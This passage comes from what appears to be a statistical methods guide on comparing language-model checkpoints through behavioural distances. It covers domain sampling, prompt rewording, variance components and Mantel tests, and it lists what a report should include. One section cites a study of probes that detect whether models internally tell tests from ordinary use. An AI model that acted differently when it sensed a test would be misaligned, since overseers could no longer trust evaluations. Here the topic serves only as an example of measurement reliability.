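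*TokenPrint* dropped each group of related models in turn, and a pair from the same group still scored higher than a pair from different groups between 82 and 90 per cent of the time. No single group of models was therefore responsible for the result, but the probes stayed the same, so this check does not show whether the result would survive other probes.

### Fixed or sampled domains

The standard error of 0.008 treats the five domains as fixed, so it assumes that a repeat of the study would draw new probes from the same domains in equal parts. It supports the claim that B has moved further than C on an even mix of these five kinds of task. That is enough for a company whose product does only those kinds of task in roughly equal amounts.

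To claim that B has moved further on tasks in general, one must treat the five domains as a sample of those the researchers could have chosen, so each domain counts as a single observation. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.200, so the standard error of their mean is 0.200/√5, or about 0.089. With so few observations, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.28. This interval includes zero, so the results don't show which checkpoint has moved further on tasks in general.

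Ten times as many probes in the same domains would cut the first standard error to 0.0024 but barely change the second. Reducing the second requires more domains. If the average difference and the spread stayed the same, it would take about 200 domains for the interval to exclude zero.

The second calculation also assumes that the researchers drew the domains at random from a larger list, which people rarely do. If they picked domains where they expected B to have changed, the average would be biased towards B, and the standard error would not reflect that bias.

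### Rewording the probes

A rewording check changes only the wording of each prompt and keeps the task the same. Every model, including the base, receives the same new wording, and the researchers compute the distances between models separately for each wording.

Wording can have a large effect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a method for measuring whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Researchers record the model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a pattern in the activations called the "probe direction". The model's score is how well this direction separates 400 other prompts, some from tests and some from real users.

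Noël wrote six introductions of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and followed each with the same task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher who used only one pair could have reached either conclusion. Two earlier studies had reported opposite signs, and both results fall within this range.

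Dividing such variation into parts shows where it comes from. In the invented table, the ten distances average 0.16. B's average is 0.014 higher and the average for code is 0.09 higher, which together predict a distance of 0.264 for B on code. The actual distance is 0.40, and the remaining 0.136 is an interaction, meaning B changed more on code than the two averages would suggest. Squaring these effects and summing them over the whole table assigns 1.7 per cent of the variation to the checkpoints, 29.5 per cent to the domains and 68.8 per cent to the interaction.

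Changing the probe domain can reorder the checkpoints only if domain and checkpoint interact, meaning that the gaps between the checkpoints' distances differ from one domain to another. If a domain raises every checkpoint's distance by the same amount, the order stays the same.

In Noël's main analysis, only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores belonged to the model. The interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the one between model and test items. Noël uses these components to calculate how reliably a study can rank models:

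$$R = \frac{V_M}{V_M+\dfrac{V_{MW}}{k}+\dfrac{V_{MI}}{n}+\dfrac{V_R}{kn}}$$

Here $V_M$ is the variance between models, $V_{MW}$ and $V_{MI}$ are the interactions of model with wording and with items, $V_R$ is the remainder, and $k$ and $n$ are the numbers of wordings and blocks of items in the study. A value of 1 would mean that the measured differences come entirely from the models. With one wording and one block, the value was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

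In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating the words in their experiments as fixed, although they were only a sample. Noël compares relying on a single wording to this mistake. Someone would make the same mistake by using a standard error that treats five domains as fixed to support a claim about tasks in general.

The percentages may not apply to behavioural distances. They describe internal activations in four models from one family, and their size depends on how much Noël varied the introductions. In another family, OLMo-2, the model's share was 13.1 per cent. But the interaction of model and wording was larger than the model's own share in all three families that Noël analysed this way. The same calculation can be used on any table of models and wordings.

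### A gap that outlasted changes of prompt

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found a difference between models that depended much less on the prompt. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and rated them from 1 to 4, with 3 or 4 counting as "accept". The table shows the percentage of papers that each of two versions of Claude Opus accepted from the same sample of 24. The gap is calculated only from papers with usable reviews from both versions, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the columns.

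| Prompt or client | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82 | 12 | 68 |
| Without a sentence warning against inflated or deflated scores | 95 | 21 | 74 |
| With a stated acceptance rate of 30 per cent | 92 | 12 | 79 |
| With a one-line system prompt in place of the client's own | 57 | 12 | 43 |

With the main prompt, 15 of 22 papers went from accept to reject and none went from reject to accept, so the gap in acceptance rates equals the rate at which the two versions disagree. When Guo ran each version again, only one paper received a different decision. Dividing the variation in the eight acceptance rates as in the invented table attributes about 90 per cent to the version, 6 per cent to the prompt and 4 per cent to the interaction between them.

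Guo's three changes were milder than Noël's 36 pairs of introductions, so this was an easier test. The later version was much stricter under every prompt, so a researcher who had tried only one prompt would still have correctly identified the stricter version.

The size of the gap was less stable, especially when Guo changed the probes, which here are papers. It was 44 points on 57 further submissions and 52 on 183 drawn at random, but only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year that neither version claimed to recognise. Guo explains the smaller gap partly by Opus 4.6's low threshold, since it accepted papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while later versions required the 52nd to 58th. All five models that reviewed both samples placed the older papers lower, so fewer of them cleared even the low threshold. Across all these changes, the results support the claim that Opus 5.5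 is stricter, but not that the versions disagree on two thirds of papers.

### Repeating the comparison on a separately built set

A more demanding check is to have another team build a new probe set from a description of the probe population, without seeing the first set or its results, and then use the same settings and scoring. If both sets lead to the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on which probes the first team chose.

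Comparing parts of a single probe set is a much weaker test. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 prompts to 100 models and had a separate language model, the reader, process the answers. They averaged the reader's activations into one vector for each model and computed the distances between these vectors. They then split the prompts into five separate subsets of 100. The distances from each subset had rank correlations of 0.940 to 0.994 with those from the full set, with a median of 0.989 over four readers.

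This is good evidence that 100 prompts are enough to represent the 500, but it does not test the choice of the 500. Nearly all of the 500 concern software work, such as changing code, writing documentation or running tests, and every subset is drawn from them. The matches-asymptote hypothesis in taxonomy, that similarity settles as more characters are compared, had the same limitation. Each subset also makes up a fifth of the full set, which raises the correlation somewhat. Comparing each subset with the other 400 prompts would avoid this.

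The choice of reader mattered more than the choice of subset. With all 500 prompts, the distance tables from different readers had rank correlations of 0.770 to 0.933.

Liu and colleagues also built a set of 100 mathematics problems. Using one of the readers, they compared each model's description from the software prompts with all 100 descriptions from the mathematics problems. The closest match was the same model in only 9 of 100 cases, compared with about one expected by chance. A model's software description was closer to its own mathematics description than to that of a randomly chosen other model 85 per cent of the time. Removing the average difference between the software and mathematics descriptions raised these figures to 25 cases and 92 per cent.

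The models therefore kept some recognisable habits when the subject changed, but not enough to identify them reliably. These figures measure how well a model matches itself across subjects, so they cannot be compared directly with the correlations of 0.940 to 0.994, which measure whether the distances between models keep their order.

### Correlating the distance tables

Researchers can compare two probe sets by computing the distance between every pair of models on each set and correlating the two tables of distances. The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply, because the distances are not independent. With 100 models, for example, each model appears in 99 of the 4,950 distances, so one unusual model affects all 99. The Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the models in one table rather than individual distances.

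1. Correlate the distances from the two probe sets.
2. Shuffle the names of the models in one table, so that all the distances of a model move together.
3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat for many shuffles or for every possible order.
4. Find the share of orders, including the original, with a correlation at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value.

In the invented example below, four checkpoints have six distances on each set.

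| Pair | Code | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E and G | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| E and H | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F and G | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| F and H | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| G and H | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The correlation is 0.96. There are 24 ways to assign the four names, and only the original one gives a correlation this high, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Treating the six distances as independent would give a p-value of about 0.001. With only three models (the base model, B and C), there are six ways to assign the names, so the p-value could not be below 1/6.

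A low p-value is evidence only that the tables have something in common, so the size of the correlation matters too. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (2020), which compares ways of measuring the distance between machine-learning tasks, reports both. Comparing two random halves of one probe set also helps. If the halves correlate at 0.98 but code and advice correlate at 0.70, most of the shortfall comes from the change of domain. If the halves correlate at only 0.75, there may be too few probes.

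The order of B and C can reverse even when the correlation is very high, because their distances from the base model are only two entries in a table of thousands. Anyone who cares about that order should compare the two distances directly.

The Mantel test can also give false alarms when the models come in families. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated two unrelated quantities at 50 places on a map, each varying smoothly so that nearby places had similar values. A test at the 5 per cent level should have found a relationship in 5 per cent of the simulations. With the strongest smoothing, it found a relationship in 25 to 40 per cent of them, and with 200 places in up to 55 per cent. Shuffling breaks up the pattern of similar neighbours, so the shuffled correlations vary too little to show what chance can produce. The partial Mantel test, which is meant to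 correct for geographical distance, had nearly the same problem.

Models with the same base tend to behave alike. Two probe sets could therefore pass the test because both place Llama models close to one another and far from Qwen models, even if they disagree about the order of checkpoints within each family. For fine-tuned versions of one base model, it is better to test those versions alone. Even then, consecutive checkpoints from the same training run tend to be alike, which can cause the same problem.

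*Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) describes leaving out one organism at a time to see how the correlation changes, as an alternative to shuffling for the partial test. Leaving out one model may change little if its close relatives remain, so leaving out whole families would be safer.

### What to report

Small choices that seem too minor to mention can change a result. Noël tried 12 ways of carrying out the published method, all consistent with its description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variation in scores, more than any other single source. During the project, even the invisible characters that end each line of text changed the sign of a main result. For others to redo a comparison, a report should therefore include:

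- the exact text of every probe, where it came from, and whether the researchers chose it before comparing any models
- the checkpoint or dated version of each model, with its system prompt, chat template, client, temperature and reasoning setting
- the number of answers per probe, and each model's disagreement with itself
- the code or model that scored the answers, including its version and how it treated refusals and missing answers
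- the formula, the unit and the weight of each domain
- the distance for every domain and every wording, alongside the average
- the standard error, and whether it treats the domains as fixed or sampled
- the results of leaving out each domain, including any that reverse the conclusion
- the complete table of answers

Readers can use the table of answers to apply their own weights, leave out other domains or score refusals differently without running the models again. This is particularly useful for commercial models, which may not stay available. For example, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026.
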